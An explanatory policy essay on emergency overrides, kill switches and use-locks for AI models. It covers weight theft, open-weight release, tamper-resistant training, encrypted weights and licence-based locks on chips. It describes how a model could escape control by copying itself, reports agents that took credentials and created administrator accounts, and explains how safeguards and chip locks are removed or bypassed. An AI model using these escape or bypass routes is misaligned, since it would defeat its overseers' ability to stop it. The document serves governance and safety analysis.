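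These objections are less damaging for a hosted model, because its operator already has full access. A messaging company that uses end-to-end encryption can't read its customers' messages, so escrow creates a new power to read them. An AI developer can already switch off its own classifiers for any customer, so requiring three approvals and a log would restrict an existing power.

This reply is convincing for overrides that the developer's own staff grant one request at a time. It doesn't justify a standing master key, which would give a government agency or a large customer a new power to open the lock at any time. Someone could steal the key long before any emergency arose, and other governments would ask for their own. The reply also leaves out the protection that slow unlocking provides. If an engineer needs several hours to unlock the model for a customer, an intruder in the developer's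 network would need several hours too, and someone might notice him in that time. A button that unlocks the model in a second removes that protection.

In an emergency, the developer can create a new permission for each request, make it as narrow as the request allows and let it expire, so no one needs a master key.

### One request, from the call to the review

The water company's request can show how these parts might fit together. The details here are invented.

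Months before the intrusion, the company passes the developer's ordinary vetting. It registers two responders with hardware keys, a telephone number for confirming requests and a list of the sites it owns. It also agrees on a duress word with the developer, which a responder can slip into a conversation if someone is threatening her. The developer appoints five keyholders in three time zones and requires any three of them to approve the most dangerous requests.

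At 02:10 one of the responders signs in with her hardware key and files a request to analyse the intruder's program and build an exploit for the flaw it used in the pump controllers. She attaches the program and the relevant logs, then rings the developer's emergency line.

The duty officer hangs up and calls back on the registered number, where the other responder confirms the request. An impostor with a stolen hardware key would fail this check unless he also controlled the company's telephone. If the officer heard the duress word, he would refuse access and call the police.

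At 02:20 he opens malware analysis for the two responders without waiting for anyone else, which is called break-glass access. He keeps the exploit locked. The developer vetted both responders in advance, and an explanation of a program the intruder already has does limited harm if it reaches the wrong person.

The keyholders receive the exploit request on their own devices. One has an engineer confirm that the attached program attacks this type of controller. Another checks the list of sites. The third asks whether the company needs a full exploit, and the responders agree that a version that proves the flaw exists without taking control of a pump would be enough. The third signature arrives at 02:45. If only two keyholders had answered, the lock would have stayed locked, and the company would have had to continue with the malware analysis and its own specialists.

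All three have signed the same text, so nobody can widen the permission afterwards without invalidating the signatures. The permission names two people, one project and one flaw. It restricts the model to an isolated copy of a controller with no internet connection, and it expires at 06:45. The server checks each request against these terms. The locks on biology and chemistry stay in place, the usual monitors keep running, and a member of the developer's staff watches the session and can end it.

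The test works on the copy at 03:30. The responders then run it themselves on the real controllers, find the flaw at two more sites and fix it. They close the permission at 05:00 but still have the exploit. The company has promised to store it offline and delete it once every site is safe, and the developer has to rely partly on that promise.

The next day, someone who wasn't involved in the decision reviews the session. She compares the log with the permission, checks that the intrusion was real and looks for any requests from the responders that went beyond the terms. She also measures the delays. Full access took 35 minutes, 25 of which were spent on the keyholders' checks, and the developer could complete some of those in advance. The company has a week to answer her questions. If it doesn't reply, as some organisations in Australia didn't, the developer suspends the company's emergency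 access until it does.

Her report is added to a count of all emergency requests. If vetted customers keep calling at night for the same harmless proof of a flaw, the developer should include it in their ordinary access so that reviewers have time to examine the exceptional requests.

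## What changes when the model can be copied

In the invented water company example, the company's permission expired at 06:45 because the developer's server would have refused any later request. If the developer had sent the company the unlocked weights instead, the company could have kept using them for as long as it liked.

A copy of a weights file works just as well as the original because it holds the same numbers. A stolen bomb would be missing from the store, but SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that an intruder can copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never find out about the theft.

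Once other people have copies of a model, a kill switch works only on the copies whose holders cooperate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it.

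A use-lock inside the file has a different problem, because the person it is meant to stop controls the file. If the lock is a separate program, such as a filter on the model's answers, that person can run the model without it. If the lock is a habit of refusing learned in training, it consists of numbers in the file, which that person can change. A thief who stole a weapon also had its permissive action link, but the link could disable the only weapon he had.

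### The arithmetic of stopping every copy

Suppose 100 people each run one copy of a model, and each copy has a 0.99 probability of stopping when ordered to, independently of the others. The probability that all of them stop is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one copy keeps running.

| Copies | Probability that all stop, at 0.99 each | Average number left running | Reliability each copy needs for a 0.99 chance that all stop |
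|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10 | 0.99999 |

These figures depend heavily on the copies being independent. If all 100 ran in one building with a single power switch that works 99 per cent of the time, the probability of stopping them all would be 0.99. The average number left running would still be one, because there would be a 1 per cent chance that all 100 carried on. Copies on a developer's own servers are closer to this case. Copies held by strangers in different countries are closer to the independent case, except that some of the strangers will refuse to shut theirs down, and if even one is certain to refuse, the probability of stopping every copy is zero.

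If criminals are using a model for fraud, stopping 99 of its 100 copies removes most of the problem. But if the model can copy itself, stopping 99 may achieve little, because the remaining copy can make more. If the number of copies doubled every day, there would be 128 after a week.

Repeating the order helps if it catches the new copies as reliably as the old ones. A day later there would be two copies on average, and a second attempt would leave an average of 0.02. But the copy that survived the first attempt probably did so because it was hard to find or its holder ignored the order, so a second attempt is likely to catch less than 99 per cent.

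### Open release

Copies spread most often when the developer publishes the model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a one-directional step, since a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close it again. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, which has a commercial interest in open release.

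Tse and colleagues think developers should set a lower limit on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and should judge a model by what a well-equipped attacker could turn it into, not by how it behaves at release. Most people lack the computing power and expertise to run and modify the largest models, but a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A safeguard that stops 999 out of 1,000 attackers may then protect nobody, because the remaining attacker can share the modified model.

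A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, which is the irreversible step. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published them, it could have withdrawn the model. Staged release works only if the developer is willing to stop, and it can't reveal problems that emerge only once people start modifying the weights.

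Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may be right about how often AI systems escape control, but their view is harder to accept when it comes to responding afterward. A developer that finds a dangerous tendency in a hosted model can stop every copy it runs, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning.

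Open-weight models are useful partly because they cannot be recalled. Hugging Face could analyse the July 2026 attack with GLM-5.2 because no provider could refuse. According to adakonig's *The Wrong Lever*, an essay on the June order against Anthropic, the company had ninety minutes to comply and its two models were unavailable for nineteen days. A hospital or water company running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have lost access to it. But adakonig also notes that with open weights, there is no one to call to have the model shut down.

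Open release matters more the closer open-weight models are to the frontier. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put them 6 to 12 months behind. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a lag of only several months. One report rated GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.8 in July 2026, but GLM-5.2 was still behind Anthropic's newer Fable 5. A use-lock on a hosted model therefore probably keeps an ability out of general reach for months rather than years, unless developers of open-weight models also withhold it.

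### Theft

Developers of hosted models have to keep the model's weights from being copied out of their systems. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote the standard report on this for RAND, an American research organisation, in 2024. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's security company, Irregular, the report identifies 38 ways to attack the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states.

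The report defines five security levels. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop more advanced criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the developer a priority target. The talk adds that some developers have kept weights on researchers' own computers as well as in data centres, which gives a thief more places to look. Level 5 is still a goal. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, describes a task force that is building prototypes in the hope of making level 5 a standard companies can adopt.

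Model weights are so large that limiting a data centre's outgoing bandwidth can slow their theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief could copy it out in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the data centre allowed out only 1 megabit per second, the theft would take about three months, giving the guards that long to notice. That limit would still let out roughly 20,000 words of text each second, which might be enough for a research team. A popular public service sends far more, so it would need a higher limit.

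A thief who steals the weights escapes both the kill switch and the outer safeguards, because classifiers and account checks aren't part of the weights file. After the theft, the developer can do little except warn people and try to find out where the copy is running.

Even if a developer protects the model file, outsiders could still learn how to make the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways outsiders could obtain a developer's methods. A person can pass on some of these methods in a short conversation. Someone who learned them would still need the data and computing power to train a model, so this is a slower route to a dangerous system than stealing one.

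### Imitation

A rival can also copy what a model does without obtaining its weights, by sending it many prompts and training another model on the replies. This is called distillation. The imitation may be worse than the original, but it belongs to whoever trained it, and shutting down the original doesn't affect it. The developer can only cut off the replies, as Anthropic tries to do with one set of Fable 5's classifiers.

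Blocking a model's dangerous replies may not be enough. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites research suggesting that even replies given with safeguards on can help draw harmful abilities out of another model. If so, ordinary use of a hosted model gives away a little of what its use-lock is meant to protect.

### A system that copies itself

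To copy itself without permission, an AI system would have to reach its own weights, move them out of the developer's network, obtain computers powerful enough to run them, start the copy there, and keep it running despite attempts to remove it. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on many of these steps separately. The models did well on several, such as renting computing power and copying weights out of a weakly protected system. They had more trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

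The results are limited because the institute used test environments, and completing the steps separately is easier than completing them in a row while a security team is watching. If an escape takes six steps and a model manages each one 80 per cent of the time, it would complete all six in about 26 per cent of attempts. If it could try ten times without being noticed, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so detecting failed attempts matters as much as making each step hard.

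The failures in those tests are also weak evidence about current models, because models from early 2025 are now far behind the frontier. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, took credentials and created administrator accounts, using skills that a model would need to escape. An agent might not need its own weights if its harness could switch to an open-weight model, but it would then be only as capable as that model.

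### Training a model to resist changes

If anyone might obtain the weights, the developer can try to make the weights themselves hard to misuse. Ordinary refusals are a poor lock because further training can undo them, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues cite findings that even training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards.

Tamper-resistant training tries to produce refusals that survive retraining. In TAR, a method Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, developers simulate someone retraining the model for a harmful purpose, then adjust the weights so that the simulated retraining achieves less. They repeat this many times while also training the model to stay good at ordinary tasks. They hope this will make removing the safeguards almost as expensive as training a new model.

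Researchers who develop such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step is one small update to the weights. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Those that withstood repeated attacks tended to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency a good deal.

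The difference probably arises because a defence trained against one narrow type of attack can fail against others, and its developers can't test every attack. Hossain and colleagues therefore built a common test. They took 21 open-weight models, including five hardened versions of one Llama model, one of which was TAR's. They subjected each model to nine kinds of modification, searching for the most damaging settings of each, and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. To exclude modifications that simply broke the model, they counted only those that lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 10 per cent or less.

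Every model failed, including the hardened versions, with at least one modification pushing each above 0.74. This is strong evidence against relying on current methods, though it shows whether a model will answer, not whether the answer would help anyone do harm. Most of the models were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and might have contained little dangerous knowledge.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, a newer paper with a more ambitious aim, asks whether a developer can release a model that works normally but can't later learn a particular forbidden ability, even from new and harmless-looking data. Such a method would have to survive the same kind of outside testing before developers could depend on it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which is broadly sympathetic to open-weight AI, still calls safeguards built into such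 models early-stage and technically demanding.

Casper and colleagues doubt that the goal should be a defence that survives more training steps. A few thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence could outlast every earlier method and still barely inconvenience an attacker. Collecting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody has established how much bigger.

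### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Keeping knowledge out of a model is easier than removing it afterwards. A developer can filter the training data, for example by removing texts about how to make biological weapons, so that the model never learns what they contain. Nobody can then get that knowledge out by weakening the model's refusals.

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others, tested this for biological threats. Its multi-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. The filtered models resisted thousands of steps of training on the missing subject, many more than tamper-resistant training has withstood in outside tests. The filter was designed for speed rather than precision, so it also removed many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues, citing this and two other studies, report that filtering did not harm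 performance on unrelated tasks.

*Deep Ignorance* and the 2026 review by Casper and colleagues share several authors, but the review also reports poor results from data filtering. OpenAI's researchers found that filtering had been ineffective for the company's open-weight gpt-oss models. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why some attempts work and others fail. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field. It does little to make a model less toxic or to keep it refusing harmful requests, and it has also worked poorly on narrow scientific topics.

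Filtering training data may be least useful against hacking, the ability that OpenAI and Anthropic lock most carefully in their hosted models. Defenders and attackers use much of the same knowledge, so a model that had never read about security flaws could not help a hospital analyst find one.

A filtered model can also look things up. In *Deep Ignorance*, a model that had no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given the relevant text. Anyone with an open-weight model can connect it to any collection of texts. A model without this knowledge might be worse at deciding what to search for and at spotting errors, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models. *Deep Ignorance* also reports a training method that made the model refuse to use such texts, but further training could undo its effect.

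Filtering is not a use-lock, because nobody can lift it for an approved user. A biologist with a good reason to ask about a dangerous virus gets no more from the model than a terrorist does. The developer could train a second, unfiltered model for the biologist and keep it on its own servers. Tse and colleagues also describe early work, so far only with small models, that gathers a chosen ability into a separate part of the model during training. The developer could then publish the model without that part.

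### Encrypting the weights

Encryption is the only one of these approaches that resembles the lock on a nuclear weapon. The developer distributes encrypted weights, and a protected area inside a chip decrypts them. The chip receives the key only after a check confirms that it is genuine and running approved software, and its owner never gets access to the decrypted weights. The owner therefore has the encrypted file but cannot run the model anywhere else. If the chip must obtain the key again every day, the developer can also stop the model by withholding it.

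Tse and colleagues call encryption with keys held on the chip conceptually promising but say nobody has demonstrated it for a frontier model. Casper and colleagues are more sceptical. Users would need specialised hardware that many of them can't afford, and the developer would have to keep the arrangement working as chips and software changed. They think it could help only in niche applications. (A chip can also carry a lock that applies to whatever model it runs, which is a separate proposal.)

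Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, might also make it possible to run the model without any chip holding a readable copy of the weights. But current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many, and it is not the largest.

A simpler option is for the developer to keep some of the model's layers on its own server. The user's computer does most of the computation but sends an intermediate result to the server, which runs the missing layers and returns the answer. The developer can stop the model by switching off its part. This setup slows the model down because the two computers must exchange messages for every fragment of a word it produces. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers from what the server returns. That has been easy with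 small models, and researchers don't yet know how much harder it becomes as models grow and developers hold back more layers.

All these arrangements restore some control by making the model less open. Casper and colleagues point out that a model which needs special hardware or the developer's server isn't open-weight in the usual sense, since the user can't run it independently. They see such methods mainly as stages on the way to full release. The methods might be more valuable to a developer that never intends to publish its weights and wants a stolen file to be useless. Even then, the protection has to work every time, because an attacker who extracts the readable weights from a single chip can publish a version with no lock.

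### An unlocked copy stays unlocked

If an emergency override involves handing over a copy of the unlocked model, it lasts as long as anyone keeps the file. Suppose the intruder had cut the water company's internet connection, so the company couldn't reach the developer's server. The developer could send an engineer with the unlocked model on a disk. Even if the company deleted the model the next morning as promised, nobody could prove that no other copy existed.

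Changing a model's key, as one might change the code on a nuclear weapon, protects only the copies that are still encrypted, because anyone with a readable copy no longer needs a key.

Small risks add up when copies of the model are handed over, in a way that they don't when it stays on a server. If each emergency delivery of a copy had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak after 50 emergencies would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. One leak would be enough to make the model permanently available, however careful the other 49 customers were.

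The developer can reduce this risk by sending something less valuable than the full model. It could prepare a smaller model that only analyses malicious programs, or lend the company a sealed machine that holds the weights in encrypted form and wipes its key after a few hours. The sealed machine is only as secure as its hardware protection, but that protection has to hold for just one night with a vetted customer, which is much easier than protecting a public release indefinitely. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer might reasonably refuse to send anything and offer to examine the intruder's program itself.

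Copies do make it easier to override a mistaken shutdown. Restoring the model requires only that someone still has the weights, and a customer who has them can restart it without asking permission.

### When copies have already spread

If an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, the practical steps are mostly modest. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove the files and any modified versions they recognise, and cloud companies can refuse to run them. Researchers can sometimes tell which original a modified model came from by examining its weights or looking for a hidden mark left by the developer, although a determined person can defeat these methods. These steps make copies harder to get, but they don't stop someone who already has a copy and their own computers to run it on.

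The case is worse if the AI system itself is spreading. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes an AI that has spread across the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic danger. It considers only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice.

| Measure | What it would take | What could go wrong |
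|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that connect the internet's networks | Control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of them probably outside the US | The AI finds routes through smaller or private networks |
| Shut down the servers at the top of the internet's naming system | Control of 12 operators, 9 of them based in the US | Other computers keep stored copies of the records, and the AI can use numerical addresses instead of names |
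| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Work at hundreds of sites in many countries | Traffic moves to satellites and private cables |
| Explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics | Perhaps 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land | Buildings shield the computers; other nuclear powers think they are under attack |
| Release programs that hunt the AI or use up its computing power | Software that doesn't yet exist | People lose control of the new programs too |

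Vermeer considers the domain name system the easier of the internet targets to shut down, because three quarters of its operators are in the US and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would fail after about a day. That would immediately hamper human responders but might barely affect a capable AI, because domain names exist for people, who can't remember numerical addresses.

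Physical disconnection would be harder for an AI to get around. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most internet traffic. This would slow an AI copying itself between continents but not stop it completely, and he thinks it is physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful.

Even a successful shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. Copies already on machines with power would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate. This is a further problem for Thinh Nguyen's claim that shutting down the internet would guarantee a stop. The shutdown could also cause payments, emergency services, traffic control and the control systems of power and water companies to fail.

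Cutting the power would stop the copies, at least until it came back. Gruetzemacher puts shutting down power and production in his most severe class of response, which he would accept only to prevent an existential catastrophe. He warns that losing power could affect people on life support and that losing digital systems could break supply chains. He recommends preparing with backup power and more resilient supplies of food and medicines, because he thinks leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the country can survive it. The same preparations would limit the damage from an order given by mistake.

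The people deciding may not know what they are facing, so a mistake is quite possible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify who or what was behind the attack before shaping an international response. A government might cut off its own hospitals to stop a rogue AI when the attacker was really a criminal gang, or start a war by wrongly blaming another country.

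Vermeer concludes that none of his global measures is likely to be reliable. He puts more hope in prevention and in agreements that governments make before a crisis to let many countries act locally at the same time. Local action is also far less disruptive. The largest models need so much computing power that many of their copies would have to run in data centres. If investigators know which data centres are running them, the authorities can cut the power to only those buildings.

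## Locks built into AI chips

The authorities can cut the power to a data centre only if they know where it is. A group that had stolen a model, or smuggled in the hardware to train one, would try to keep its location secret. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and offline. In his design, the chip therefore stops working unless it keeps receiving fresh permission.

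Supporters want the lock on the chip because a thief can copy a model's weights but not an advanced AI chip, and very few companies can make such chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that the supply chain for the most advanced chips lies within a small number of allied countries. Only those countries would have to agree to build the locks in. The lock would apply to any model the chip ran, including a stolen or open-weight one.

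### How an operating licence works

CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would keep the chip from operating without up-to-date firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it) and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version of this idea, known as offline licensing because the chip itself doesn't have to be online:

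1. The manufacturer gives the chip an identity that is very hard to change and a private key that no other chip has. It also stores the licence issuer's public key in the firmware.
2. The owner sends the chip's identity to the issuer, by email or through a website, and the issuer decides whether this owner may use it.
3. The issuer writes a small file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of work, and signs the file with the issuer's own private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the issuer can produce it.
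4. The chip checks the signature and the identity, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It records the number and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until it receives another licence.

In a milder version, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, an expired licence leaves the chip running at reduced capacity.

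The chip must record which licences it has used, or its owner could load the same one forever. Ordinary memory is a poor place for this record because the owner could restore an earlier copy. Petrie suggests using fuses that the chip can burn but not repair, although an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year life would need licences that lasted at least 18 days on average.

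His 2025 design avoids this limit. Each time the chip needs permission, it generates a new random number and accepts only a licence issued in reply to that number. The owner therefore cannot reuse an old licence or save one for later.

### How long a refusal takes to work

Suppose a licence allows 10²¹ operations and the chip does 10¹⁵ a second. The licence lasts 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. An issuer who wants to stop the chip can only decline to renew the licence, so the chip could keep running for up to 11.6 days. If the issuer decides at a random point in the licence, the average wait before the chip stops is 5.8 days.

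That is for a chip that is always busy. If it were busy half the time, the allowance would last 23 days. Petrie's 2024 design instead counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, because they track how long the chip has been in use. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. A licence could also expire on a fixed date, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back.

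In a data centre whose licences began on different days, the chips would stop one by one, and half would be off after 5.8 days. A training run spread over all of them would probably fail well before that. A finished model that needed only eight chips could move to the eight with the most allowance left and run for nearly the full 11.6 days.

Shorter licences stop a system sooner:

| Operations allowed | Longest run after the last licence | Licences per chip each year | Requests per second from a million chips |
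|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 11.6 days | 32 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 28 hours | 315 | 10 |
| 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1 hour | 8,760 | 278 |
| 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1 minute | about 526,000 | about 16,700 |

A large computer service could handle even the amount of signing in the last row. The main drawback of short licences is that every user depends on the issuer staying reachable. With one-minute licences, a two-minute fault at the issuer would stop every chip that needed a licence.

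An owner can guard against such faults by keeping a spare licence. With a spare of the longest duration, the chip could survive an outage of at least 11.6 days, but it could also run for up to 23 days after the issuer decided to stop it. Any reserve that protects users from an outage delays a shutdown by the same amount. Petrie wants chips to store several licences to avoid needless interruptions, but he also worries about stockpiling. He suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators ask for a report, signed with the chip's private key, showing that the chip has used its old ones.

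The operating licence in the CNAS proposal, which Axios presented as the "ultimate kill switch", would act slowly compared with OpenAI's Control Room, which stops a job on the company's own servers within 35 seconds. A licence is useful mainly for chips that no friendly party can reach.

### When the issuer is down, coerced or hostile

To prepare for network failures that cut chips off from the issuer, Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. But in that design the counter returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a blackout, a hospital's chips would need a new licence from the issuer before they could do anything, and the network might be down too. The 2024 design handles this better because the owner can store an unused licence in the chip's memory.

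An issuer could combine the two approaches by giving a hospital emergency licences for the 16 chips that run its essential services, each lasting, say, two weeks. The thousands of other chips in the building would get none. Using the licences would be an emergency override, which the issuer would authorise in advance and review afterwards. Each licence names one chip, so a thief couldn't use it on another.

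If someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's signing key, emergency licences would not help for long, because the chips would accept only licences signed with that key. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Someone who stole the key could license any chip indefinitely.

An attacker might also coerce the issuer into licensing a forbidden chip. This is harder if several issuers must sign each licence, a form of k-of-n control. Petrie mentions two thirds of the approved regulators as a possible rule. With six regulators, an attacker would then need to control four to license a chip, but only three to block all renewals. If five of the six had to sign, the attacker would need five to license a chip but only two to block renewals.

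A hostile issuer is harder to deal with. If a government stopped renewing licences during a trade dispute, the lock would be working as designed, and a foreign hospital would have no technical remedy. Any key that let the hospital renew without the issuer would also let it ignore a justified shutdown. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if a key is stolen. A buyer's government could hold the key for its own batch, but then the seller's government couldn't stop those chips. Requiring signatures from both would give each a veto, so either one could still shut the hospital out.

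### Getting round the lock

Petrie's 2024 design needs no new hardware, so it is quick to introduce but easier to attack. An owner might tamper with the wiring that feeds the counter or exploit a flaw in firmware that the manufacturer has already signed. CNAS acknowledges that companies don't usually design the security features on commercial chips to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It suggests starting with chips that permanently show signs of tampering, which may be enough where inspectors can visit, and working towards chips that resist tampering. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security.

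The 2025 design is meant to make physical attacks impractical by scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks for permission separately and controls a minor but essential function, such as routing data left or right. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100, an NVIDIA chip that many AI developers have used.

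Suppose an attacker must bypass all 10,000 blocks on a chip, and has a 99.9 per cent chance of bypassing each one without damaging the chip. His chance of bypassing them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Small failure rates add up against the attacker here, as they do against a government trying to stop every copy of a model. But the calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently, and one mathematical flaw in the signature method could open them all at once. Petrie therefore wants several kinds of block on each chip, including some that don't use cryptography. He has published only a design, not a working chip, and he accepts that faulty blocks could stop legitimate users.

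Locks on chips are much better at preventing large projects than small ones. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more by an opponent such as a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. If a skilled team needed a week to unlock each chip, it would take 192 years to unlock 10,000 of them but only two months to unlock eight. Eight might be enough to run a stolen model. An operating licence could therefore hold back a secret attempt to train a frontier model but fail to stop someone from running a few copies of an existing one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) claims only that firmware controls would reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips.

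Chips already sold are another gap. Petrie thinks the H100 has the features his 2024 design needs, including protection against reloading older firmware, so a firmware update might add the lock. He estimated that a first version would take three months and a sturdier one six. Governments could require the update, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty, but smugglers would have no reason to install it.

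New chips would gradually outnumber these old ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, the unlocked chips would provide half of the total after 10 months, a quarter after 20 and a sixteenth after 40. It would become harder to compete at the frontier with old chips alone, but they could still run the models they run today.

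### Licensing the job instead of the chip

An operating licence doesn't distinguish between a chip that analyses X-rays and one that trains a dangerous model. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned Petrie, Aarne and colleagues to explore a more ambitious system, which they describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the system would put each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitored every instruction and data transfer. The processor could enforce limits and prove to outsiders that the owner had obeyed them, without revealing the owner's data.

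*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes a possible rule that would require a licence only for computations above a certain size. A government could then halt large training runs without interrupting hospitals' ordinary work. Developers might try to split a large run into pieces below the limit, so the supervisor would also have to recognise pieces of the same run. Another rule would require the chip to encrypt any model weights that leave it.

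The interim report expressed confidence that some version was feasible but said several technical problems remained. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses building the system into new chips, adding it to existing ones, and changing only the firmware or software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that engineers had still hardly examined the ones that policy proposals rely on.

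### NVIDIA's objection and foreign distrust

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, rejected the idea of built-in locks in August 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw and a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. NVIDIA's chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems, so an attacker who gained control of the switch could do serious harm. NVIDIA compared the proposal to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

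This is a strong argument against a chip that obeys a remote command to stop, but a weaker one against an operating licence, because an attacker has no such command to send. An attacker could block renewals, but the owners would have until their licences expired to restore them. In NVIDIA's comparison, the car would need a new permit every 12 days. The owners would also know about the lock, whereas NVIDIA objected partly to controls that work without their knowledge and consent. CNAS would apply licences mainly to data-centre chips, so most scanners and radar systems would not need them.

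Still, the signing key is a central weakness of the kind NVIDIA describes. Splitting the key among several issuers makes an attack harder, but a bad decision by those issuers could stop far more chips than any single customer's mistake. NVIDIA's historical example, the Clipper chip, is less convincing. The flaw that Matt Blaze found let users escape government access to their calls, so it showed that a chip's owner might get around such a lock, rather than that outsiders could use it against the owner.

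Foreign customers may object even if the engineering is sound. In summer 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over claims that its chips could report their location and shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). NVIDIA denied that its chips had such functions. ITI, a technology trade association, argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that even compulsory tracking would suggest growing US government control and push customers towards other suppliers.

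CNAS and Petrie reply that a lock could open markets, because the US government might allow sales of locked chips to customers who can't buy unlocked ones. That offer appeals to buyers with no good alternative, but it will appeal less as Chinese chips improve. If customers moved to chips without locks, the US would lose both the sales and the control.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, is meant to prevent chip smuggling, not to stop dangerous AI systems. The May 2025 version would have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law, as TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported. It would also have required the Commerce Department to assess other mechanisms, including ones that slow a chip down or switch it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress'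 Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

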